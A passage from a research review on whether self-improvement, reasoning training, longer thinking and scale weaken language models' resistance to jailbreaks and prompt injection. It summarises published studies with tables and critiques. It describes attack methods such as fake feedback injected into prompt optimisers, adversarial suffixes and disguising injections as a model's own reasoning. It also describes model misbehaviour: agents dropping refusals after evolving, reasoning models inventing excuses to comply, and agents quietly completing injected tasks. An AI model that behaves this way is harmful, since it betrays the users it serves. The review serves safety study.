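0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

The measured refusal rate was 5.6%. The close match may be partly luck, because three answers to the same request are not really independent. Still, it suggests that an optimiser can remove most refusals by adding a step that is sensible for ordinary coding. Telling the selector to consider safety raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

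The AFlow result is much worse than those of AgentBreeder's capability-only runs, which had no consistent effect on safety. One possible reason is that AFlow optimised for coding and the safety test also consisted of requests for code, so behaviour that helped with coding carried over to the test. However, the AFlow result comes from a single run of one search.

### Did self-improvement cause the failures?

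When an agent fails after changing itself, the change may not be the cause. Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, and a small difference in the first step can grow over a long task. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that Shao and colleagues compared average safety before and after evolution without tracing failures to the evolution itself. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain the fall in SE-Agent's refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% on 160 malware requests, but something other than the agent's experience might. SE-Agent's later prompt also contained an instruction to use past strategies to complete the current task, which could have discouraged refusals whatever the strategies were.

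SEABench tests a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, bank records and health appointments. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can rewrite one other part of itself: its standing instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills. Each of the 48 test sequences has five ordinary tasks during which the agent may update itself, followed by five safety tests with updating switched off. A copy of the agent that never updates itself takes the same tests. Das and colleagues attribute a failure to self-evolution if the evolved agent fails, the copy stays safe, and a language-model judge finds that an earlier update contributed, scoring the connection at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

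Across 720 safety tests on three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), Das and colleagues attribute failures in 316 (43.9%) to self-evolution. The twins failed none. The evolved agents were more capable, completing 47.2% of these tasks compared with 35.7% for the twins. Agents that could rewrite their tools and skills had the highest rate of attributed failures (55.8%), compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. In one case, a tool the agent had written hid private details only when the agent specified it, instead of by default.

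Das and colleagues started with tests that the twin had passed, then had a program rewrite them up to five times, looking for versions that the evolved agent failed and the twin passed. The twins' perfect record results from this selection, and the 43.9% does not estimate how often self-improving agents fail in ordinary use. Even two identical agents would differ on some tests by chance, and such a search would tend to find those tests. Running the whole search on two agents that never evolve would show how many of the 316 failures the search could produce by itself.

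Das and colleagues also count failures on every version of the tests tried during the search, which is a fairer comparison. The evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the twins failed 833 (24.3%). On 514 versions only the evolved agent failed, and on 242 only the twin did, so both failed on 591. More than half of the evolved agents' failures therefore also occurred without evolution, which supports the original objection to simple before-and-after comparisons. The results also suggest that evolution added some failures, though probably fewer than the gap of about eight points implies, because the search was designed to find tests that the evolved agent would fail. Many versions are also rewordings of one another, so they aren't independent tests.

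The wording of some tests raises another doubt. In one published example, an agent had adopted a rule to include full insurance numbers in all benefits paperwork. It later included the user's insurance and bank details in a note telling a friend about being late for dinner, but the test prompt had explicitly asked for those details. Other prompts told the agent to apply "your standing preference" from earlier tasks, which means little to a twin agent that never formed one. These cases show learned habits overriding discretion, but only when the user's prompt strongly encouraged it.

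Das and colleagues acknowledge that their twin differs from the evolved agent in every update, so the comparison can attribute a failure to self-evolution as a whole but not to any particular update. Testing a single update would require a twin that differed in that update alone. For the rule about insurance numbers, this would mean deleting only that rule from the evolved agent and rerunning the dinner test, preferably many times.

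### Which results concern attackers?

Most of these failures involve no attack technique. SEABench excludes adversaries by design, and Shao and colleagues put harmful questions and malware requests to the models directly, without jailbreak techniques. The results are still relevant to jailbreaks, because an attacker can simply ask an agent that has stopped refusing plain requests. But they do not show whether an agent that still refuses plain requests has become easier to trick, and they provide no evidence about prompt injection.

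The closest thing to a before-and-after test of adversarial inputs is SEAgent's response to phishing. After self-training, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing sites and from 55.6% to 72.7% on phishing emails. The samples are small, since the whole test has 140 cases in 10 categories, and part of the rise reflects competence rather than gullibility. In the phishing example that Shao and colleagues describe in detail, the original agent clicked on a text box and got stuck, while the trained agent continued and pressed the button that led to the malicious page. The original agent avoided the trap because it failed at the task, much like the weak models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested. The harm to the user is real either way, but a fair test of judgement would count only the runs in which the agent got far enough to face the choice.

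Another experiment measured models' vulnerability to an attack, but not whether self-improvement increased it. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each project into a tool. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.27% to 7.28%. When the prompt told the model to check for safety first, refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models could therefore spot much of the hidden code when prompted to look for it.

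### Attacking the optimiser

An attacker can also target the improvement process. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, studied optimisers that use a language model to rewrite a system's standing instructions. The system answers a batch of user queries, a scoring model rates the answers, and the optimiser uses the results to write new instructions. In the main experiments, this cycle runs for 50 steps with 10 queries each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answers the queries and rewrites the instructions, which start as a single line telling it to be a helpful assistant.

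Zhao and colleagues then gave the system 300 harmful requests, in plain form, from HarmBench, a standard collection. They report the highest attack success rate at any step minus the rate at the start. This is a cautious choice, since a developer might stop at any step, but the final instructions might be less damaging than this figure suggests.

| What the optimiser receives | Starting ASR | Highest ASR | Reported change |
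|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, genuine helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, genuine correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| Harmful queries, scores replaced by a measure of harm | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
| Harmful queries with fake scores written into them | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| The same fake scores, with the defence | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

(Some changes differ slightly from the gap between the two columns because of rounding.)

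The first two rows show what happened when the system received many harmful queries but nobody tampered with the scores. The optimiser soon wrote instructions to refuse such queries when its goal was helpfulness, but made the system more compliant when its goal was correctness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness score already somewhat favours harmless answers. A developer who switches from one reasonable-looking score to another could therefore lose a safeguard they didn't know they had.

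The increase of 0.48 requires an attacker to control the real feedback, for example by breaking into an outside scoring service. The optimiser still treats the scores as a measure of helpfulness, but more harmful answers now score higher. A second, quite different optimiser gave almost the same increase, 0.45.

The fake-score attack needs much less access. The attacker adds text that looks like feedback to ordinary queries, giving high scores to requests likely to draw a harmful answer and low scores to the others. This is a prompt injection aimed at the optimiser. When only 10% of the queries came from the harmful set, the ASR still rose by 0.10, although Zhao and colleagues compare this with the all-harmful run, not a clean run on the same mixture. Combined with the correctness score, the fake scores raised the ASR by 0.48, as much as full control of the feedback did.

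Zhao and colleagues propose a defence they call highlighting, which puts markers around each query so that the optimiser can distinguish the user's text from the genuine score that follows it. It reduced the increase from 0.23 to 0.07, but the test did not include an adaptive attacker who revises the fake scores to get around the markers. They report no loss of utility, but they base this on helpfulness scores for answers to harmful queries, which do not measure utility on benign ones. Highlighting also cannot help when the genuine score itself is corrupted. For that case, they suggest scoring answers with several independent measures and investigating when these disagree, which they leave to future work.

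## Reasoning training and longer thinking

Absolute Zero is one example of reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out its working, or chain of thought, before it answers. Reasoning training suits a before-and-after test because it clearly raises capability and the original model is often available for comparison. This test shows how the new weights affect robustness. Researchers can also vary how long a finished reasoning model thinks, which shows the effect of a longer chain of thought.

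### Self-jailbreaking after training on maths and code

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared nine openly available reasoning models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to the ordinary models they were trained from. They asked each model 313 harmful questions without using any jailbreak technique. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the questions, compared with fewer than 5% for the ordinary models.

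The training data was unrelated to harmful requests. The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles. UniReason was trained on 47,000 maths problems and rewarded for correct answers, and another model was trained on solutions to coding problems. Absolute Zero's training had reduced the share of safe answers by at most 11.6 percentage points, though this was measured on different questions and models.

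GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and any answer rated above 1 counted as harmful, even a vague one with a single useful detail. The same standard applied before and after training, so the increase is real, but an attack success rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were usable instructions.

Many chains of thought contained an invented excuse for complying. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. Other excuses were that the user was writing fiction or was merely curious. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. More than 85% of these chains also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the reasoning models classified 95% to 99% of the questions as unsafe, so they could still recognise harm. Yong and Bach also searched the s1.1 training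 data for the most common excuses and found none of them.

### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach propose that reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general, and that the excuses it generates then lower its internal estimate of how harmful a request is. They tested this mainly on s1.1-7B, which is based on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

At each layer of the network, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Yong and Bach recorded these states in the original Qwen model while it complied with requests and while it refused them. The difference between the two averages gives a "compliance direction". They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in the same way, by comparing responses that classified requests as unsafe with responses that classified them as safe. The score for a state h is

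score = (h · v) / ‖V‖,

where v is the direction at that layer and V joins the directions from all layers into one list. A high compliance score means that the state resembles those in which the original model complied.

Yong and Bach measured compliance scores at the end of each harmful question, before the model had written any reasoning. The original model's score was strongly negative and s1.1-7B's was strongly positive, so training had moved the model towards complying even before the reasoning started.

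In 102 cases that Yong and Bach had checked by hand, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, the changes almost disappeared (−0.2 for compliance and +0.1 for harmfulness). They could also restore refusals by adding the harmfulness direction to the model's internal state just after an excuse.

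The rewriting experiment measured internal scores, not final answers, so it does not show how many harmful answers the excuses caused. Excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. If a model with an ASR of 80% had refused in all those cases, its ASR would still have been 32% to 64%, far above the original models' 5%. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain the rest.

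Reasoning data may not be necessary to weaken refusals, since earlier studies found that training ordinary models on harmless data can also do so. A useful control would be to train the same Qwen model on the same 1,000 problems with the worked reasoning removed. If refusals fell just as far, the cause would be further training in general.

### What 50 safety examples restore

Yong and Bach then repeated the s1.1-7B training with 50 safety examples mixed into the 1,000 problems. Each example contains a harmful request, a chain of thought that reasons about the request and the policy forbidding it, and a refusal. The ASR on plain harmful questions fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on GPQA or on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The same method reduced the ASR of a Llama model from 81.7% to 8.1%.

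The protection was weaker against jailbreaks. Three known techniques succeeded against the retrained s1.1-7B in 14.3% to 16.8% of attempts, and prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of thousands of jailbreak tactics, succeeded in 19.7%. Without the safety examples, all four rates were between 85% and 93%. Yong and Bach give no jailbreak results for the original Qwen model in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the 50 examples restored all the resistance that reasoning training had removed.

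More examples of the same kind add little. On WildJailbreak, the Llama model trained on 50 examples had an attack success rate of 24.6%, compared with 21.4% for another method that used the full set of 1,000. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data should include adversarial prompts as well as plain harmful ones. RECAP, a method that trains on flawed chains of thought, had a rate of 11.3%.

The retrained s1.1-7B still produced excuses in about 37% of its safe answers, but refused anyway. A monitor that checked only for excuses in the chain of thought would therefore raise many false alarms. GPQA and MATH-500 do not measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

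### Reasoning and non-reasoning models under attack

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, tested a wider range of attacks on three pairs of models, each made up of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. They ran 35 automated tests, called probes, from an open-source toolkit. On average, the reasoning models were slightly more robust, with an ASR of 42.51% compared with 45.53% for the ordinary models.

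The table gives the ASR in percent for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning model.

| Attack | Probes | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks | 1 | 3.7 / 81.5 | 40.7 / 81.5 | 48.1 / 25.9 |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 0.0 / 47.4 | 0.0 / 42.3 | 23.1 / 0.0 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 26.0 / 26.2 | 26.1 / 31.3 | 59.6 / 65.9 |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 59.2 / 55.2 | 55.4 / 62.1 | 33.7 / 42.3 |
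| Overriding instructions | 6 | 52.0 / 52.6 | 68.1 / 54.1 | 82.0 / 68.0 |
| Malware requests | 4 | 89.5 / 64.2 | 88.6 / 61.7 | 75.1 / 70.6 |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 37.2 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 10.0 | 50.0 / 1.1 |

The overall difference is small, but some attacks show large differences in opposite directions. Tree of attacks, an automated method that builds jailbreaks in several steps and drops unpromising ones, had an average ASR of 63% on the reasoning models and 31% on the ordinary ones. Malicious web scripts had an average ASR of 4% on the reasoning models and 33% on the ordinary ones.

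The overall result also depends on the mix of attacks, because role-play jailbreaks make up almost half of the probes. If all seven categories count equally, the average ASR is 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the ordinary ones, so the small advantage of the reasoning models disappears.

The gap between 63% and 31% depends on a single probe and is reversed for Llama. All six percentages for that probe match whole numbers out of 27, which suggests that each model had only 27 scored answers. Even so, the difference between DeepSeek's two models, apparently 1 success versus 22, is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

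The paired models also differ in more than reasoning. The Qwen pair consists of a specialised coding model and a general reasoning model. The Llama pair consists of a Meta model with 70 billion weights and an NVIDIA model with 49 billion. One of the three researchers works at NVIDIA. The DeepSeek pair is the closest match, since both models are the same size and made by DeepSeek. Its reasoning model was much better at refusing requests for dangerous code, but much worse against the tree of attacks and the adversarial suffix, which is a string of text added to the end of a harmful request.

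Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may try to make sense of everything in a prompt, including a strange suffix that an ordinary model would ignore. This is plausible for DeepSeek and Qwen, but the study measured only outcomes. Reading the chains of thought from successful attacks would be a simple way to check.

### Longer thinking with the same weights

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the thinking time of 12 openly available reasoning models by setting budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When a model reached its budget, they cut off its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If it ended its reasoning early, they added "Wait" to its chain of thought so that it would continue.

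Longer thinking generally helped against prompt injection. In this test, the material the model had to process contained an unrelated instruction. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of these instructions with the smallest thinking budget and about 75% with the largest. Longer thinking also helped against prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make the model reveal a secret from its standing instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret in about 60% of cases with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest.

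Longer thinking made little difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every thinking budget. Wu and colleagues note that Zaremba and colleagues had already found that longer thinking helped OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against prompt injection but had limited benefits on harmful requests.

The prompts probably explain much of this difference. In the injection test, the prompt included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model having more room to recognise and apply that rule. They suggest that extra thinking helps less with harmful requests because those are more ambiguous. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' view that a model needs something to make it consider who wrote an instruction. None of these tests used attacks designed to target the chain of thought, so the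 gains might be smaller against a more determined attacker.

### When longer reasoning hurts

The results reverse if an attacker can read the chain of thought. When Wu and colleagues checked the chain of thought instead of the final answer, longer thinking made every type of attack more successful. One 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of thinking to below 20% with 16,000. The models' resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

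Part of this result is a matter of simple probability. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing forbidden material, the probability that a chain of L tokens reveals some is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real models may not have a constant minimum risk like this, but a longer chain always has more places where a leak can occur.

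How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker seeking a secret or harmful instructions succeeds if they appear in a visible reasoning chain, even if the final answer omits them. But a prompt injection usually has to change the final answer to succeed, so Wu and colleagues consider the fall from 90% to below 20% less worrying in practice. Their measure can also count a chain as a failure when it mentions an injected instruction only to reject it.

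Hiding the chain of thought is only a partial solution. In a public competition, contestants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least 10 times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. If a model can call tools while it reasons, an attack can also cause harm before the model gives a final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this with a prompt that let models write tool calls in their chains of thought. Phi-4's reasoning version resisted 100% of attacks at 100 reasoning tokens, but only about 87% at 8,000. They describe this result as preliminary because the models had no built-in ability to use tools.

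Tools can also bring outside text into the chain of thought. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the reasoning models tested could identify a passage about an unrelated question as irrelevant when asked. But when the researchers inserted the same passage into a model's chain of thought, the model tended to continue the passage's line of reasoning. Prompting it to think again helped only a little. An attacker may not need access to the chain of thought. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), disguising an injection as the model's own thinking more than tripled the injection's success rate on one of the three models tested, though the effect varied between models.

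### Switching reasoning on and off

Some services let customers choose whether a model reasons before answering. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, tested both settings on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. In multi-turn attacks, where the attacker can respond to each refusal, the attack success rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. For single prompts, the rates were 34.15% and 23.98%. Each setting had 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 97 multi-turn conversations, enough to rule out chance as the main explanation for either drop.

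Cisco sells security products and says in its summary that the findings inform one of them, Cisco AI Defense, so it benefits if customers believe that models need outside protection. That is a reason to treat its general warnings with caution, but it gives Cisco no obvious motive to favour one Grok setting over the other.

A larger problem is that the switch may change more than reasoning. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) notes that the reasoning switch in its tests of Qwen3-32B also changed the output format, token allocation and stopping rules. Outsiders cannot inspect Grok's weights, so they cannot check whether xAI changes anything else when reasoning is on, such as how much safety training the model has had. Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative, not causal.

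Tests of other models do not show a consistent benefit from reasoning. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) reports that switching reasoning off in Qwen3-8B reduced the success rate of one prompt-injection format by 21 to 39 percentage points, while the rates for other formats stayed level or rose slightly. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested was better at detecting prompt attacks with reasoning off, although the reasoning settings allowed only brief thinking.

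Prompt injection success rates for Anthropic's recent models differ slightly with and without extended thinking, in both directions. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that prompt injections against computer-using agents succeeded 0.43% of the time with extended thinking and 0.39% with standard thinking. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was lower with extended thinking, at 12.0% compared with 14.4%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, with Anthropic's safeguards on, the rates for Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser were 0.5% with thinking and zero without it. With thinking but no safeguards, the rate was 31.5%, so the safeguards made a much larger difference than the thinking mode did once they were on.

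### Which part of the gain costs robustness

Reasoning training weakens safety mainly when it leaves out safety examples. Better reasoning does not seem to require this loss, because s1.1-7B reasoned about equally well with and without the 50 safety examples. The original version could therefore have been safer with about the same reasoning ability, and its loss of refusals looks more like drift than a true trade-off. This conclusion is less certain for jailbreaks, which the 50 examples did not fully stop. If reasoning models do more to interpret strange prompts, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, some of that vulnerability could come from the reasoning ability itself.

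Longer thinking most clearly improves robustness when the model has an explicit rule to apply and attackers cannot read the chain of thought or attack through it. For harmful requests, the effect may depend on how the model was trained to use its reasoning. Yong and Bach cite a 2025 study, SafeChain, which found that preventing reasoning models from thinking made them substantially safer. Cisco found that Grok was less safe without reasoning. The difference could arise if xAI had trained Grok to check requests as it reasons and the models in SafeChain had no such training. To test this, a developer could train two copies of one model, only one of them with safety examples, and attack both with reasoning on and off.

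## Larger and newer models under the same attacks

Besides reasoning training, developers get more capable models by making them larger and by replacing old versions with new ones. To learn whether this makes models easier to attack, researchers usually run the same attacks on a range of released models.

### Early results

Some of the first evidence came from a contest, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), that offered prizes for tasks on which language models get worse as they get bigger. One of the 11 winning entries tested prompt injection. Its prompt tells the model to copy or capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. The prompt then gives a few worked examples and a last sentence containing a command, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves. The model should copy the command like any other sentence.

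The smallest models did badly because they could not yet do the copying. Results improved until training reached about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then got worse in every model family. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models had learned to continue the pattern, while larger ones followed instructions well enough to obey the command. Consistent with this, some of the worst results among large models came from two families that developers had fine-tuned using human ratings.

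These results do not translate directly into attack success rates, because the contest scored models by their loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. If p falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the loss rises from 3.2 to 4.6, but the model would almost certainly have failed either way. The contest also looked specifically for tasks on which bigger models do worse, so a winning entry doesn't show that the effect is typical, although checks on private models that the entrants could not test make a fluke unlikely.

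In AgentDojo, a year later, more capable models again tended to be easier to attack. Across the ten models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the correlation between benign utility and attack success rate is 0.73, calculated from the published figures. One likely reason is that weak models often failed to carry out injected instructions they had accepted.

### Being fooled and being useful to the attacker

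The ASR is therefore the product of two probabilities:

ASR = P(the model obeys the injection) × P(it completes the attacker's task, once it obeys).

Suppose a weak model follows 60% of injections but completes only 30% of the injected tasks it attempts. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A strong model follows 30% of injections and completes 90% of the injected tasks it attempts, so its ASR is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The strong model is half as likely to follow an injection, but attacks on it succeed one and a half times as often.

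For deciding whether to deploy the strong model, the 27% is the relevant figure because it is how often an attack does its damage. The first factor, how often the model obeys the attacker, is more relevant to whether capability makes models more gullible. The second factor, how often an obedient model completes the attacker's task, cannot exceed 1. Greater competence can therefore raise the ASR only until models can complete nearly everything an attacker asks for, after which any further rise must come from models obeying more often.

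In 2024 even strong models failed to complete some harder tasks that attackers set them. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker tells the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did one of the two things but not both.

The best way to estimate the second factor would be to give each model the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests. Benign utility is a rough substitute. The table's last column divides the ASR by benign utility to estimate how often each model obeyed the attacker. All figures are percentages.

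| Model | Benign utility | ASR | Estimated obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4 | 1.0 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 8.4 | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5 | 20.0 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1 | 12.2 | 34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6 | 25.6 | 56 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1 | 26.7 | 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4 | 28.6 | 45 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 11.3 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 47.7 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 33.9 | 43 |

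The correlation between benign utility and estimated obedience is 0.37, about half the original figure, and with only ten models it could easily be due to chance. Competence may therefore explain much of the AgentDojo pattern. However, the correction could be too strong, because if the attackers' tasks are easier than the users' tasks, benign utility understates how often weak models could complete the attackers' tasks. The difference between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o is harder to explain by competence, since they had nearly the same benign utility but attacks on GPT-4o succeeded four times as often.

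### Size without safety training

Classifiers largely avoid the problem of competence, because an attacker who wants a wrong label does not need the model to do more than label a text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, therefore turned language models into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising spam and judging whether a film review is positive. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had labelled the text correctly before the attack.

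Howe and colleagues mainly tested Pythia, a family of ten research models with about 8 million to 12 billion weights in the versions they used. All ten share a similar design and the same public training data, and none has had safety training. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

Each attack added a short string of text to the end of the input. The simplest tried random strings. A second, called GCG, used the model's weights to find the most promising changes to the string. The third, BEAST, built the string piece by piece, keeping the best candidates at each step. The methods were the same for every model, but each searched for a new string for every model and input, so a large model could not look robust just because the string had been written for a smaller one.

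Model size had no consistent effect on how easily attacks succeeded. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to judge whether one word was longer than another. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed harder to attack on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

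Howe and colleagues also attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, counting only requests that the model had refused before the attack. Here every increase in size made the model more robust. They attribute this to the chat versions' safety training, which the classifiers lacked.

### Size with adversarial training

To test that explanation, they trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so making the models more robust did not reduce their capability on these tasks.

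Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computing power overall, because each round required more. Models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it. Larger models generalised better when the attack changed. After training on strings at the end of the input, they were also fairly robust to strings placed 90% of the way through, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust to strings at the beginning.

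Howe and colleagues then asked how much computing power an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 2% on the spam task as the defender spends more on training. Their results roughly follow a power law,

A = k × D^s,

where D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's, and k and s are constants for a model of a given size. For every size, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much on training would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. If both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

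Larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favour, which means a higher k in the formula. Howe and colleagues suggest that for sufficiently large models, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights. The comparison also leaves out an advantage for the defender, who spends compute on training once, while this attacker spends it again on every input. But an attacker who finds a single string that works on many inputs would avoid most of that compute.

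### Search rankers

More recent studies have tested prompt injection directly. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that sort search results by relevance. The attacker plants an instruction in a document to get it ranked higher. One such instruction tells the model to choose the document, and another changes the criteria for relevance.

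The table shows the second version, with the model choosing the best of four documents. Ranking quality is measured without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The keyword search that supplied the documents scored 0.51.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Ranking quality | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.72 | 89.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 0.72 | 90.5% |
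| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 0.62 | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.72 | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 0.75 | 96.7% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.72 | 96.3% |
| Flan-T5 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 6.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 3 | 0.69 | 5.3% |

In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, larger models were generally much easier to attack. Low competence explains the result for the smallest Gemma model, which ranked documents worse than keyword search and probably made little use of their contents. But competence is a poor explanation for the rise in ASR from 39% to 89% between the Gemma models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, because they ranked documents almost equally well and the attacker's task only required naming a document. This is some of the better evidence that larger models can follow injected instructions more often.

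The pattern does not always hold. When the model compared only two documents, the same attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, 3.3% against the next smallest and 98.2% against the one with 14 billion weights.

Flan-T5, an older family of Google models, ranked documents about as well as much larger models and resisted nearly all the attacks. Yin and colleagues credit its encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. The study included only one such family, so Flan-T5's training could equally be responsible. Flan-T5 also failed to produce a valid ordering when asked to sort a full list. It may resist injected instructions partly because it is worse at following unfamiliar instructions in general, which would fit the explanation McKenzie and colleagues gave in 2023.

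### Agents with access to a terminal

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. It combined 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software, with 56 attacks hidden in places like file contents, file names and program output. A language-model judge decided whether each attack had influenced the agent's actions, and separate automated checks looked for concrete results, such as a stolen file or a changed password. The table gives percentages for some of the models, with the judge's assessment of ordinary tasks in the second column.

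| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, judge | ASR, automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5 | 29.9 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.5 | 33.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 65.0 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5 | 41.9 | 36.2 |

Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5 illustrate the formula. According to the judge, injections influenced the small Llama model slightly more often than GPT-5, but the checks found a concrete result in 16.2% of Llama's runs and 25.8% of GPT-5's. If the judge's figure roughly measures obedience and the checks measure completed attacks, Llama finished about 54% of the attacks it obeyed and GPT-5 about 98%. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at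 the finished work would often have noticed nothing wrong.

This calculation doesn't work for GPT-5.4, because the automated checks found more successful attacks than the judge did. Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers and found that it tended to miss successful attacks. The size of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is therefore uncertain. The ASR fell by about half according to the judge and about a quarter according to the automated checks. With 1,599 attacked runs per model, even the smaller fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

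Across 16 of the models, those with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, as counted by the judge (a correlation of −0.28). The larger of two Llama models was more robust than the smaller, as was the larger of two Gemma 3 models, but Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights had a higher attack success rate than the version with 14 billion.

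Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest attack success rates, 3.2% according to the judge, but the figure is misleading. A spending limit cut its runs short, which can prevent an agent from finishing the attacker's task as well as the user's. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as robustness.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the scaffold. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks against the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 succeeded again. Some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even in the original scaffold, since all 456 were chosen because they had succeeded once. Still, the models may rank differently by vulnerability in another scaffold.

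### Matching models on ordinary accuracy

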